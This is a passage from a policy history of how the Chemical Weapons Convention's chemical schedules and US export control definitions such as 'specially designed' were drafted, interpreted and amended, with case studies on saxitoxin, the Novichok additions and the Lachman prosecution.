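Western companies disliked it intensely. Drug firms make small amounts of highly toxic substances in research laboratories, and they did not want inspectors there. Scientists could also object that thousands of compounds might qualify and that nobody had measured the toxicity of many of them. Britain studied perfluoroisobutene, a very toxic gas that is an unwanted by-product of chemical plants, sometimes in rather large amounts. Italy argued in a working paper that toxicity is a poor guide to a chemical's usefulness as a weapon, since an army also needs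 cheap raw materials, easy synthesis and suitable physical properties.

These objections were good, even if they came from interested parties. A list of everything poisonous enough would have repeated the problem that toxicity classes had already caused in Article II. In 1989 the delegations dropped the fourth list and created a second part of Schedule 2 for the same type of chemical. The only entry they agreed on was the pesticide amiton, a relative of the nerve agent VX. The final treaty added perfluoroisobutene. But factories that could switch to making chemical weapons were still not covered.

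### Chemists on the delegations

Experts began with toxicity, the part of risk that a laboratory could measure. Sweden's *Working paper on toxicity criteria for "Key CW-precursors"* (1982) records that the chairman of the working group on chemical weapons consulted delegations and their scientists about standard tests in the spring of 1982. The procedures adopted that year prescribe one test by injection under the skin and another by inhalation. For each test, they cover the animals, the test substance, the method, and how to evaluate and report the results.

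Their effect on the final wording was small. The treaty's guidelines mention "lethal or incapacitating toxicity" but give no figure. For precursors, which need not be very toxic themselves, the test is whether the chemical takes part in the final stage of making a listed agent. Writing and applying that test both require a chemist's knowledge.

The Australian delegation is the best documented case of a chemist and lawyers drafting together. The historian David Lee writes in *The Australia Group at 40*, published in Pearls and Irritations, that the chemist, Mathews, joined Australia's defence science organisation in 1968 and spent part of the next decade analysing chemical warfare agents and their precursors. In 1985 Mathews wrote the first list of precursors for the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate export controls on such chemicals. The foreign minister, Gareth Evans,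 later sent a small team to Geneva, including Mathews as scientific adviser and Tim McCormack as adviser on international law. Lee credits Mathews with drafting the schedules, the provisions for revising them and the inspection protocols.

That credit is probably too generous, since the rolling text already contained three schedules in August 1989. But the team did much to finish the work. On 19 March 1992 Australia presented a complete draft treaty, which kept all the agreed language of the 220-page rolling text and offered a solution for every open point. McCormack reports in *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* that 23 members of the conference praised the draft and that the chairman drew heavily on it for the final version. McCormack, who was a member of the team, also thinks the negotiations would not have ended in 1992 without the draft,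 but this is harder to check.

Other governments contributed research. Finland published a series of reports on how to take and analyse samples. The thirteenth, in 1988, described a prototype database for identifying the listed chemicals. Britain had donated samples of these chemicals. The Canadian Government's *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987), which the University of Saskatchewan carried out under contract, examined what inspecting stockpiles and the civilian chemical industry would involve. Britain's delegation had a technical adviser too, Graham Cooper. In his 1990 article *Inspections on Request*, he advised states against making life difficult for inspectors to protect secrets, and recommended a practical working relationship with the chief inspector.

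### The chemical industry joins in

Chemical companies took little interest until 1986 or 1987, when a treaty suddenly looked possible. On 12 October 1987 the board of the American Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90% of US chemical production, announced its support. In the same statement, the board opposed expanding the planned inspections and said no routine system could be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions. In June 1989 industry representatives from the United States, Canada, Australia, Europe and Japan met delegations in Geneva to discuss the draft treaty.

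The largest meeting took place in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989, with 66 states and many companies. The United States and Australia had first announced it as a conference on trade in ingredients for chemical weapons. Many developing countries suspected a plan to extend export controls, which they considered discriminatory, and the organisers changed the theme to support for the treaty. Companies from around the world jointly declared for the first time that they would work with governments towards a global ban, and agreed to set up a permanent industry forum in Geneva.

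The companies helped to write the treaty because it would govern their own factories. Inspectors might see production plans, process designs and customer lists that a competitor would pay for. French negotiators submitted a detailed proposal on secrecy, and in 1989 the committee began a separate annex on confidential information. The annex obliges the Director-General of the inspecting organisation to protect data that a state designates as confidential. An accompanying paper proposed four classes of information, ranging from public to most sensitive.

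Governments gained advice they could not have got elsewhere and an ally when parliaments voted on the treaty. The companies gained influence over what the treaty covered. Their opposition helped to defeat the fourth list, and they pressed for thresholds high enough to spare small research laboratories. Even so, inspectors got wide access. Thakur writes in the introduction to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru 2006) that the treaty's monitoring reaches into private business to a depth and breadth nobody had contemplated before or has copied since.

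### Trying the draft on real factories

In February 1988 the Soviet Union formally proposed that states test the draft's inspection rules on their own chemical plants. The idea had a few precedents, including a Dutch workshop in 1986. The committee wrote guidelines for preparing and conducting a trial. Eighteen states from all the political groupings reported results in 1988 and 1989, including Brazil, Hungary, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union. Most chose a civilian plant that made or used a Schedule 2 chemical.

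One problem was deciding what to inspect. The draft referred to a "facility", which is clear if a plant makes one product on one production line. The term is less clear for a multi-purpose plant, which may make a pesticide in some vessels one month and a drug ingredient in the same vessels the next, and which shares storage tanks and pipes with neighbouring buildings. The treaty now uses three nested terms. A "plant site" contains one or more "plants", and a plant contains "units", the sets of equipment needed to make a particular chemical.

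A chemical sample is strong evidence of what a plant has made, but it can also reveal a secret recipe, and the portable instruments for analysing samples on site were not fully developed. Several teams found that auditing the plant's records could reduce the need for samples. Inspectors also had no agreed way to settle a disagreement or resolve an anomaly during a visit, and some national laws needed study before foreign inspectors could enter private property. The negotiators concluded that they had to improve the model agreements, the templates that the organisation and a government would use to draw up inspection rules for a given site.

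In these tests, each government inspected a plant of its own choosing, usually with the owner's help, and no owner was trying to hide anything. The tests could show that a rule was unworkable, but not that it would detect cheating.

The trials' clearest effect on the treaty concerned plants that made no scheduled chemicals. Mathews recounts that some teams visited multi-purpose plants and organophosphorus pesticide plants, which their operators could readily have adapted to make scheduled chemicals. Iraq had recently used both types in its weapons programme. By 1990 the negotiators accepted that the inspection system had a gap.

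### Other chemical production facilities

The same kinds of reaction produce nerve agents and everyday products. Mathews lists phosphorylation as a step in making tabun, sarin and VX, and also insecticides, flame retardants and oil additives. Fluorination is used to make sarin and soman, and also refrigerants and anaesthetic gases. A list of dangerous chemicals therefore cannot identify a plant that could make them but currently makes something else.

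West Germany proposed in 1988 that every state keep a register of its chemical industry, from which the organisation would pick plants at random for short checks. A German trial in June 1989 indicated that inspectors could finish a check within a few hours. Critics asked what "chemical industry" meant and feared thousands of visits to irrelevant plants. Britain suggested letting states choose the sites, within a quota, but critics replied that these visits would look like accusations disguised as routine checks.

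The chairman's commentary, the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), lists "other chemical production facilities" among the few issues on which negotiators had still not reached consensus in June 1992. The chairman therefore wrote the solution, aiming for a text that was balanced overall and that member states could adapt later.

That solution is based on what a plant produces rather than on a definition of the chemical industry. It uses the term "discrete organic chemical", which covers "all compounds of carbon except for its oxides, sulfides and metal carbonates". The compound must be identifiable by its chemical name, and by its structural formula and registry number where these exist. So "discrete" refers to single substances, as opposed to mixtures such as crude oil. A site has to be declared if it made more than 200 tonnes of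 unscheduled discrete organic chemicals in the previous year. The limit is 30 tonnes for a plant making a compound that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

The definition of a discrete organic chemical covers millions of compounds, including alcohol and aspirin, so the rule selects plants by tonnage and the three elements, which are proxies for the ability to make weapons. Phosphorus is in every major nerve agent, sulphur in mustard gas and VX, and fluorine in sarin and soman. A company can apply these tests without knowing anything about chemical warfare. But the rule covers large plants that make one harmless product and could not easily make another, and it may miss small, versatile plants that stay below the limits.

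Negotiators tried to compare the risks directly. Mathews recalls the question of how a laboratory that makes one gram of sarin a year compares with a pesticide plant that makes thousands of tonnes and could readily switch to making sarin. This was too difficult to settle in the negotiations, so they left such assessments to the future inspectors. Inspections of the other facilities could not begin before the treaty's fourth year.

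By 2008 the inspectors had made more than 500 of these visits. Mathews judged that the visits had gone well overall, though in some countries inspectors had reached fewer than 1% of the sites. Some of the inspected sites turned out to be irrelevant, because the declaration forms included too little about what each site did. Mathews wanted the forms to state the production processes and whether the equipment was dedicated or multi-purpose. Those details are much closer to what had worried the negotiators than tonnes of output are.

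### Does yeast perform synthesis?

The declaration rule applies to chemicals "produced by synthesis", but the treaty does not define synthesis. This omission hardly mattered for most organic chemicals in 1992, because companies made them by reacting one substance with another. But yeast produces thousands of tonnes of ethanol, which is also a discrete organic chemical. A fuel-alcohol plant or a large brewery must declare itself only if fermentation counts as synthesis.

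A biochemist can say that fermentation counts as synthesis, because yeast enzymes carry out chemical reactions and Article II defines production as the formation of a chemical "through chemical reaction". A plant manager could answer that the industry has always distinguished synthesis from fermentation and that the negotiators had chemical plants in mind. The purpose of the rule doesn't settle the matter. Declarations from brewers would swamp the inspectors with sites of no interest, but exempting all biological processes would also exempt modern biotechnology plants, some of which could make toxic substances. In 2008, Mathews listed biological production among the advances that might open new routes to Schedule 1 chemicals.

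The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board agreed with the biochemist. It argued that chemical and biological production were no longer clearly separate and that the product should count, whatever process made it. Member states debated the point for years without agreeing on one reading, so each national office could decide whether its country's fermentation plants had to be declared. The ban applies either way, because Article II covers a poison made in a fermenter like any other, even if the plant was never declared.

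## Naming families instead of single items: reading and repairing the chemical lists

A control list can name a single substance and print its registry number, a unique identifier assigned by the Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS). It can also describe a chemical family, meaning a molecular structure with positions that may hold any of a stated range of groups. The CWC's original schedules used both methods. Anyone can look up a number, but recognising a member of a family takes some knowledge of chemistry, and most officials who check shipments have little.

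### The first entry on Schedule 1

The first entry covers the nerve agents sarin and soman. The treaty prints it as "O-Alkyl (≤C10, incl. cycloalkyl) alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)-phosphonofluoridates" and gives the two agents as examples, with their registry numbers. It is easiest to read from the end:

- "Phosphonofluoridates" is the fixed part, a phosphorus atom bonded to a fluorine atom, two oxygen atoms and a carbon atom.
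- "Alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)" is the group attached directly to the phosphorus. Alkyl groups consist only of carbon and hydrogen, joined by single bonds. This one must be methyl, ethyl or one of the two forms of propyl, which have one, two and three carbon atoms.
- "O-Alkyl (≤C10, incl. cycloalkyl)" is the group attached through an oxygen atom. It may be any alkyl group with up to ten carbons, including groups with rings.

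Sarin has a methyl group in the first position and a three-carbon group in the second. The treaty does not name cyclosarin, which Iraq made in the 1980s, but the entry covers it because its six-carbon ring fits the second position.

The size of the family follows from the number of groups that fit. With three carbons there are two possible groups, because the chain can attach at its end or at its middle. The number then rises quickly:

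| Carbon atoms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-chain alkyl groups | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 39 | 89 | 211 | 507 |

These add up to 879 groups. Each can be combined with any of the four groups allowed in the other position, which makes 3,516 substances, not counting rings. With rings, the total exceeds two million, according to Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023) in *Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List*.

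A table of registry numbers could not replace this entry. It would be enormous and would still have gaps, because CAS assigns numbers only to substances that somebody has reported, and nobody has reported most members of the family. A government that wanted to evade the table could make a member that had no number yet.

Family entries also have limits. A molecule with eleven carbons in the second position is outside the entry, although it would still count as a chemical weapon under Article II if its holder meant to poison people with it. Other families are broad enough to include ordinary products. The widest entry on Schedule 2 covers chemicals with a phosphorus atom bonded to one small alkyl group and to no other carbon atom, and the drafters had to exempt an insecticide, fonofos, by name and number.

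### What a customs officer can look up

A chemist who knows a molecule's structure can check it against the first entry in about a minute, and two chemists will nearly always agree. A customs officer usually has an invoice with a name and perhaps a registry number. If the chemical is a member of the family other than sarin or soman, neither the name nor the number will appear in the schedule.

Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2020) explain in *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents* that single entries also cause trouble. Costanzi is a chemist, Koblentz studies biological and chemical weapons policy, and Cupitt worked on export controls in the US government. They give four correct names for one listed ingredient of the nerve agent VX, but control lists print only one name per entry. Registry numbers avoid that problem but create another, because CAS gives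 separate numbers to a chemical's salts, its mirror-image forms, and versions containing a heavier or radioactive isotope. One family on Schedule 2 has ten basic molecules but 84 known variants.

The Australia Group, the export control forum of 42 countries and the EU, names every substance individually. Its list of precursors had 89 entries in 2023, each with a name and a registry number. Costanzi and colleagues say the group does this because chemists write the list but exporters and licensing officers use it, and the officers are under pressure to keep trade moving. By contrast, the CWC schedules are mainly for the OPCW's inspectors and officials, who can interpret a chemical structure.

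The Australia Group's simpler list had a gap. When Syria joined the CWC in 2013, it declared 25 tons of an ingredient for nerve agents that a Schedule 2 family covers but the Australia Group's list did not name. Costanzi and colleagues suggest that Syria may have turned to it after having difficulty buying the ingredients for VX, though Syria's motive is uncertain.

### The shellfish problem

Saxitoxin is a single chemical, but a search for its registry number in Schedule 1 can miss it. The United States Army isolated the toxin in the 1950s as a possible weapon, in the form of a salt. Laboratories mostly buy that salt and one other. According to the OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014), however, the number in Schedule 1 belongs to the free base, which is unstable and rarely traded. A customs computer that compared only registry numbers would therefore miss the form that the army had put into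 weapons.

The negotiators who added the numbers in the late 1980s understood them as "identification aids" and did not expect them to determine what an entry covers. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board took the same view in 2006. To a chemist, the entry obviously covers the toxin in all its usual forms. But nobody wrote this beside the numbers, where a customs officer would look for it.

The rules attached to Schedule 1, reproduced in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, did more harm. A state may transfer a Schedule 1 chemical only to another member state, and may hold it only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Both governments also had to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before every transfer, however small. That is a reasonable precaution for sarin, but laboratories also use saxitoxin, another Schedule 1 chemical, to check that shellfish are safe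 to eat.

The algae that produce saxitoxin multiply in blooms known as red tides. People who eat shellfish from the affected water can die of paralysis, and there is no specific antidote. In the 1990s the only internationally accepted test for the toxin used mice, and laboratories had to calibrate it with pure saxitoxin. One supplier shipped the toxin in units of 360 micrograms, which is less than a lethal dose.

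Before the treaty took effect, a laboratory could get more saxitoxin within days. Afterwards it could wait as long as six or eight weeks, according to the OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998), a report on a meeting held that September. Laboratories could not order early because nobody could predict when a red tide would come or how long shellfish would stay poisonous. Supplies of radioactive saxitoxin, which researchers needed for newer tests and for work on an antidote, had stopped except in countries that could purify their own. Thirteen of the scientists signed a statement that the 30-day rule put lives at risk, and asked the OPCW to accommodate transfers of less than 5 milligrams.

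This was an over-inclusive translation failure, because a rule the drafters had written for stocks of weapons applied in full to a vial for testing mussels. Governments fixed it fairly quickly. On 9 October 1998, two weeks after the seminar, the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a temporary guideline on saxitoxin transfers, and in January 1999 it endorsed a Canadian proposal to add a paragraph to the treaty's Verification Annex. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (1999), the new paragraph removes the 30-day wait for transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes, and requires governments only to notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer. No state objected, and the change took effect on 31 October 1999.

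The limit suits a testing laboratory because five milligrams is enough for about 14 of the supplier's units. Its safety is less clear, since adults have died after swallowing between 0.5 and 12.4 milligrams. But governments must still report every transfer, so nobody could build a military stockpile from such small amounts unnoticed.

The treaty forbids a state that receives a Schedule 1 chemical from passing it on to a third state, which makes it hard for a company to import saxitoxin and sell test kits abroad. Canada and Britain proposed a second repair in November 1998, an exception for saxitoxin, but withdrew it when the Council could not reach consensus.

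Each government then had to change its own rules. The OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) lists Finland as the first to report that it had done so. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Part 712* requires three days' notice to import a small amount of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, instead of the usual 45. The UK government's *CWC Schedule 1 licencing regime exemptions* (2025) also address the confusion over registry numbers. They exempt saxitoxin in commercial test kits, giving the free base's number and then adding its salts, mirror-image forms and labelled versions in words. This wording is longer than the treaty's, but an officer can apply it without knowing what the negotiators understood.

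### Adding the Novichok agents

On 4 March 2018, somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. A second exposure, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, led to a woman's death. OPCW experts confirmed the identity of the chemical, a Novichok agent that was not on any of the schedules.

Article II already covered the agent, but an unscheduled chemical is not subject to the declarations, production limits and transfer rules that apply to scheduled ones. Many countries also copy the schedules into their export control lists, and a purpose test is of little help to an officer deciding whether to open a parcel.

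States can add a chemical through the simplified procedure for the annexes, which Canada had used for saxitoxin, without a formal amendment. The Director-General evaluates a proposal within 60 days. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the 41-member Executive Council recommends that the member states adopt or reject it. If a state objects during the next 90 days, the annual conference decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the member states receive notice of it.

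The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018. Russia followed with its own on 29 November. Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) reproduces both texts as the conference finally adopted them, and they show two ways of drafting:

| | United States, Canada and the Netherlands | Russia |
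|---|---|---|
| Entries | Two broad families | One narrow family, two single substances and a group of carbamates, which belong to a different class of poisons |
| Range | Hydrogen or up to ten carbons in some positions, up to ten carbons in others | Only methyl or ethyl in the narrow family, up to ten carbons in the carbamates |
| Examples | One member from the far end of each family, with no known registry number | Specific agents, of which only the carbamates have numbers |

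Russia's narrow family contains six substances, if mirror-image and similar variants are left out. Counted the same way as sarin's family, each of the two broad families contains more than a hundred billion, even if those with rings are excluded, and almost none of these substances exist. The broad families are massively over-inclusive on paper, but they burden industry very little because the compounds have hardly any commercial use.

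The joint proposal gives two odd examples, each with ten-carbon chains at several positions. There is no sign that anyone has made either substance. The examples mark the outer edge of the family without revealing which member poisoned people in Salisbury. A list of single chemicals would have to name the agent to control it.

The Canadian printing also contains what is almost certainly a printing error. Its English text limits the groups to "< C10" (fewer than ten carbons), while its French text has "≤ C10" (ten or fewer). Under the English version, the examples would fall outside their own families. Because the entries define families, the missing line under the symbol excludes most of their members.

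The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal on 14 January 2019. On 25 February it voted on Russia's proposal and did not adopt it. According to CBW Events, which publishes daily reports from the treaty's meetings, many delegations were content with the first four of Russia's five groups but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April Russia objected to the decision on the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the decision on Russia's, so both proposals went to the annual conference.

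The four governments and the OPCW's staff held consultations over the summer. On 24 September Russia submitted a revised text with four groups instead of five, which took account of the Director-General's evaluation and the Council's discussion. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that Russia had first objected to the Western proposal but relented after making its own.

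Two of Russia's four groups fell entirely within the Western families, so they added no chemicals to the schedule, but they let each side support a decision that contained its own text. The other two, a single substance and the carbamates, did add new chemicals. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) combines the two decisions, which added four entries to the schedule. The entries took effect on 7 June 2020, though the Canadian treaty series gives 5 February 2021 as the date for Canada.

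If nobody had objected, the joint proposal would have taken effect around October 2019. Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months, which is not long for a treaty with 193 members. The objection also gave Russia time to bargain, and without that time its carbamates would probably not be on the list. Chemistry World noted that the new entries were the first chemicals members had added since the treaty took effect in 1997, and they still appear to be the only ones.

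### Families for people who are not chemists

The 2019 changes put the agents on Schedule 1 but left out their ingredients. The Australia Group, which is smaller and more like-minded, soon added 24 of these ingredients to its own list, again naming each one individually. Seventeen belong to a single class, but the Novichok families on Schedule 1 allow for many more members of that class. Four of the omitted chemicals had never appeared in the literature and so had no registry number, and a company could still make and export them.

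Costanzi and colleagues propose that the Australia Group describe these ingredients as a family that mirrors the entries on Schedule 1. They suggest testing this approach on this class because its members have no significant commercial use and laboratories buy them only in small quantities for research. They accept that a family must not be so broad that it covers harmless products, a concern that would matter much more for ingredients with a large civilian market.

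To address the customs officer's problem with software, they first translated the lists into chemical structures. The group's website, Costanzi Research, presents five lists, including the CWC schedules, the Australia Group's precursors and the chemical part of the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list. For each entry, it gives a drawing of the molecule, or of the family with its variable positions, and shows which other lists cover the same chemical. It also gives structural identifiers, strings of text that a computer can convert back into the structure.

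The 2020 article proposed a tool that would search such structures automatically. Drug companies had already sponsored similar software to check compounds against narcotics laws, which also use families. By 2023 the group had a working prototype, the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool. An officer enters a chemical's name, registry number or structural identifier. The software converts it into a standardized structure, so that a salt or a labelled version counts as the same chemical, and compares this with the listed single chemicals and the general structures of the families. Within seconds, it shows how many entries match on each list. An officer can therefore find a chemical that a family entry covers without printing its name or number.

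The prototype depends on commercial software to convert chemical names and registry numbers into structures, and some conversions fail. It could not recognise a radioactive version of one VX ingredient by name or registry number, but it found the match once the user entered a structural identifier. Officers seldom have these identifiers, so Costanzi and colleagues want the United Nations system for labelling hazardous chemicals to require them on safety data sheets, which often travel with a shipment. They also found the interface too complicated for people without chemical training. The prototype was still in field tests in 2023.

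The tool would still require interpretation, because somebody has to turn each legal entry into a general structure, and that person decides the doubtful cases for every officer who uses the tool. A programmer who worked from the Canadian English text would exclude the ten-carbon groups without anyone noticing. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has recommended treating labelled and mirror-image versions as belonging to the same schedule as the parent chemical, and the software does so, but that recommendation does not bind national courts. Costanzi and colleagues say that each country would have to adapt the database to its own law. Each country would also have to decide who is responsible if the software misses a listed chemical.

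## Defining by design: critical technologies and "specially designed" in export law

Engineers can rarely describe a jet engine part as exactly as chemists can draw a molecule, or family of molecules, on a control list. The skill of making the part is even harder to specify. Export law therefore often covers items because they were "specially designed" for a particular use. For decades, US law had no general definition of that term.

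### From CoCom to a national list

From the early 1950s, the United States, its NATO allies except Iceland, and Japan coordinated their controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The members agreed informally on a list of strategic goods to keep from Communist countries, and each enforced it through its own law. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took over much of its list but does not name an enemy bloc.

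When a Wassenaar state proposes a change to the control list, technical experts from the member governments discuss it in Vienna before the annual meeting decides by consensus. Other groups of states, including the Australia Group, keep similar lists for missile, nuclear, chemical and biological goods. Most of the US Commerce Control List comes from these shared lists, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2012 draft rule, *"Specially Designed" Definition*.

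A typical entry combines technical parameters with notes that add or remove cases. One US entry covers valves that measure at least 5 mm, have a bellows seal, and are made of or lined with aluminium or a nickel-rich metal. A note to an entry on composite materials exempts half-finished pieces for sports goods such as golf clubs. Many entries end with the words "and specially designed components therefor". Engineers can check the technical parameters by measurement, but not whether a component is "specially designed".

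### The Bucy report

In 1976 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, proposed a different basis for export controls. J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice-president of the electronics company Texas Instruments, chaired the panel. The other members came from companies such as General Electric and Xerox and from government bodies including the Commerce Department and the CIA. Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as microchips.

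The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report, argues that knowing how to design and manufacture a product matters far more than the product itself. Taking a product apart rarely shows how to make it, but a country that has learned the process can keep improving on it. The subcommittees ranked 17 ways technology passes between countries. Factories that the seller builds and hands over ready to run were at the top, along with licences that include extensive teaching, while ordinary product sales and trade exhibits were near the bottom.

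The panel wanted governments to shorten the CoCom list drastically and concentrate on three categories: detailed design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" equipment that completes a production line, and products sold with sophisticated instructions. Officials would judge other products by their "intrinsic utility", meaning what they enable a user to do, rather than by how the buyer promised to use them.

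The four subcommittees reached this view independently, which makes it more convincing, although it also suited companies that wanted to sell more products abroad. The Defense Department had asked the panel to identify every technology that needed protection, but the panel studied only four fields and recommended that expert groups do the rest. It also noted that some CoCom countries had the power to control goods but not technical data. A list of know-how would have had little effect there.

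### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

Congress adopted the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Defense Department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies and repeated the panel's three categories almost word for word. The department started the programme in 1980 and hired a research organisation, the Institute for Defense Analyses, to run it. Working groups of experts from government, industry and universities wrote the list's sections.

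By 1982, the Commerce and State Departments and private companies were complaining that the list was not specific enough for daily use. A few years later, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that much of what the Defense Department was trying to control could not practically be controlled, as its consultant Steve Gould recounts in *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the list in 2006. GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) describes a process that failed at almost every stage:

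- The department aimed to update all 20 sections at least every four years. Nine had not changed since 1996, including those on electronics and nuclear technology, and the biomedical section did not exist.
- The working groups had no shared understanding of "militarily critical". One chair supplied a definition, while others left it to each member's judgement.
- Twenty defence organisations were supposed to check the drafts, and GAO interviewed 19. Eight said they lacked the expertise, and five said they never commented. Programme officials counted silence as agreement after 30 days.
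- The list still included microprocessors at performance levels that Commerce had stopped controlling.

The Air Force had told its staff in 1996 not to use the list, and Commerce relied instead on the judgement of Defense Department specialists. The Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendations but planned little new action. In a 2013 follow-up, GAO found that each section had since been updated at least once, but that updates had stopped and the list was out of date again.

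Neglect and a budget of about $2 million a year explain part of this, but the task was also difficult. An enforceable entry needs a limit that an exporter can check and that other governments will accept. The engineers knew which processes mattered, but they had to choose exactly where each became critical, then revise that limit as the technology spread. Setting such a limit is especially hard for know-how because it passes between people in lessons and conversations.

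The control lists cover know-how by tying it to products. Under a general note in the US list, technology needs a licence if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its listed performance. This reverses Bucy's plan, because the list of products determines which know-how the law covers.

### Two readings of "specially designed"

In 1975 the US delegation told CoCom that members had used the phrase "specially designed" in several cases where they had difficulty defining the equipment exactly. It had become a way to complete an entry when the experts could not supply a number. According to the minutes, the phrase meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". It appeared more than 100 times in the 1988 US control list, which did not define it.

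The best-known dispute over the phrase "specially designed" began with a hot isostatic press, a machine that squeezes material from all sides until it is dense enough for uses such as rocket parts. Exporters needed a licence for presses with a chamber at least 5 inches wide and for any "specially designed" controls. In 1985 an American company, Fiber Materials, agreed to supply the Indian government with an 18-inch press. In 1987 it changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, just under the limit. On the same day, its president signed a letter promising that the control panel would have spare capacity for a larger press. The company shipped the press and panel without a licence in 1988, and in 1991 its engineers connected the panel to a bigger press from Switzerland.

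Prosecutors argued that the panel was "specially designed" for large presses because its makers had built it to run them, even though it could also run small ones. The company argued that the phrase covered only equipment made exclusively for large presses. The jury convicted the company, a subsidiary and two executives. The trial judge then saw the CoCom minutes, which the government had kept classified, and acquitted the defendants because the phrase was too vague for a criminal case.

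The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that acquittal in *United States v. Lachman* (2004). Dictionaries supported both readings, so the judges looked at the purpose of the 1979 Act. If "specially designed" meant exclusively designed, a manufacturer could avoid the law by adding a harmless second use. The court held that a device is specially designed for a listed product if its makers intended it for use with that product and it can be used that way. It also rejected the widest reading, under which any device usable with a listed product would qualify.

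The judges disregarded the CoCom minutes because the government had never published them. That rule is sound, since people cannot follow a definition they are not allowed to read, but it meant that the drafters' only recorded explanation of the phrase had no legal weight. Officials also disagreed about the meaning. The First Circuit's *US v. Walter Lachman*, a 2008 ruling in the same case, mentions a former Commerce specialist who had told numerous exporters that the phrase meant "exclusively designed".

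The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinates controls on missile parts, had adopted a narrow definition of "specially designed" in 1991, but US rules applied it only to missile items. Exporters of other items had to read the court's opinion, ask Commerce for a ruling or guess.

### Rewriting the phrase, 2010 to 2013

In August 2009 President Obama ordered a review of export controls. The United States had two main lists, the State Department's Munitions List for arms and the Commerce Department's list, mostly for dual-use goods. Many entries on the Munitions List covered any part "specifically designed or modified" for a weapon, however trivial. The reformers wanted to keep the important items on that list and move the rest to the Commerce list, where the rules are more flexible. A 2013 memo by the law firm Gibson Dunn quotes Defense Secretary Robert Gates as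 wanting a system that "dispenses with the 95 percent of easy cases".

Nobody had a complete inventory of these parts, so Commerce needed a general phrase to cover them and finally had to define "specially designed". In December 2010 it asked the public how to describe listed items more clearly, and in July 2011 it published a first definition and nine objectives. One objective was that exporters, prosecutors and juries should be able to apply the definition without having to "divine the intentions of the original designer".

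The 2011 draft therefore ignored design intent. Companies pointed out that this could unintentionally let a part's first use determine its status, so a general-purpose part that happened to go into a military vehicle first could become a military part. Commerce discussed the problem with its technical advisory committees and in June 2012 published a second draft that brought intent back as a reason for exempting a part.

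In the Federal Register's *Feasibility of Enumerating "Specially Designed" Components* (2012), Commerce also asked whether it could avoid the phrase by naming every component. Of the four people or organisations that replied, two expected great difficulty and two were more hopeful. Officials expected the work to take many years, partly because the other states would have to approve changes to shared entries.

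The second draft drew 31 comments, and some argued that "specially designed" already had a natural meaning. In *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that firms in similar industries were interpreting the phrase very differently. Some applied the missile definition to everything they made, while others treated any slightly modified part as specially designed. This put cautious firms at a disadvantage to competitors who read the phrase more loosely. The final rule appeared on 16 April 2013 and took effect that October. The State Department (2013) adopted a closely matching definition for its own list.

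### A bolt and a bracket

The drafters found it easier to say what "specially designed" should leave out than what it should include, so they used a method they called "catch and release". An exporter first checks whether either list names the part. If neither does, the exporter applies two broad tests that catch parts and then six exemptions that release them.

Suppose a company makes an aluminium bracket to hold a radio in a military transport aircraft, and a bolt of unusual length to fix the bracket in place. Neither list names them, but entry 9A610.x may still cover them because it controls parts "specially designed" for military aircraft without saying which parts. In the table, "lightly controlled" refers to goods that Commerce controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, such as most airliners.

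| Step | Bolt | Bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Catch: did development give it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the entry? | No | No |
| Catch: is it a part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item? | Yes | Yes |
| Release: has the government already ruled that it falls outside the phrase? | No | No |
| Release: is it a fastener, washer, spring, wire or similar, whatever its form? | Yes, so the exporter stops here | No |
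| Release: does a part with the same function and performance, differing at most in fit, serve in an unlisted or lightly controlled product that has reached production? | | No |
| Release: did its developers know it would serve both listed products and unlisted or lightly controlled ones? | | No |
| Release: did they develop it for general use, with no particular product in mind? | | No |
| Release: did they develop it only for unlisted or lightly controlled products? | | No |
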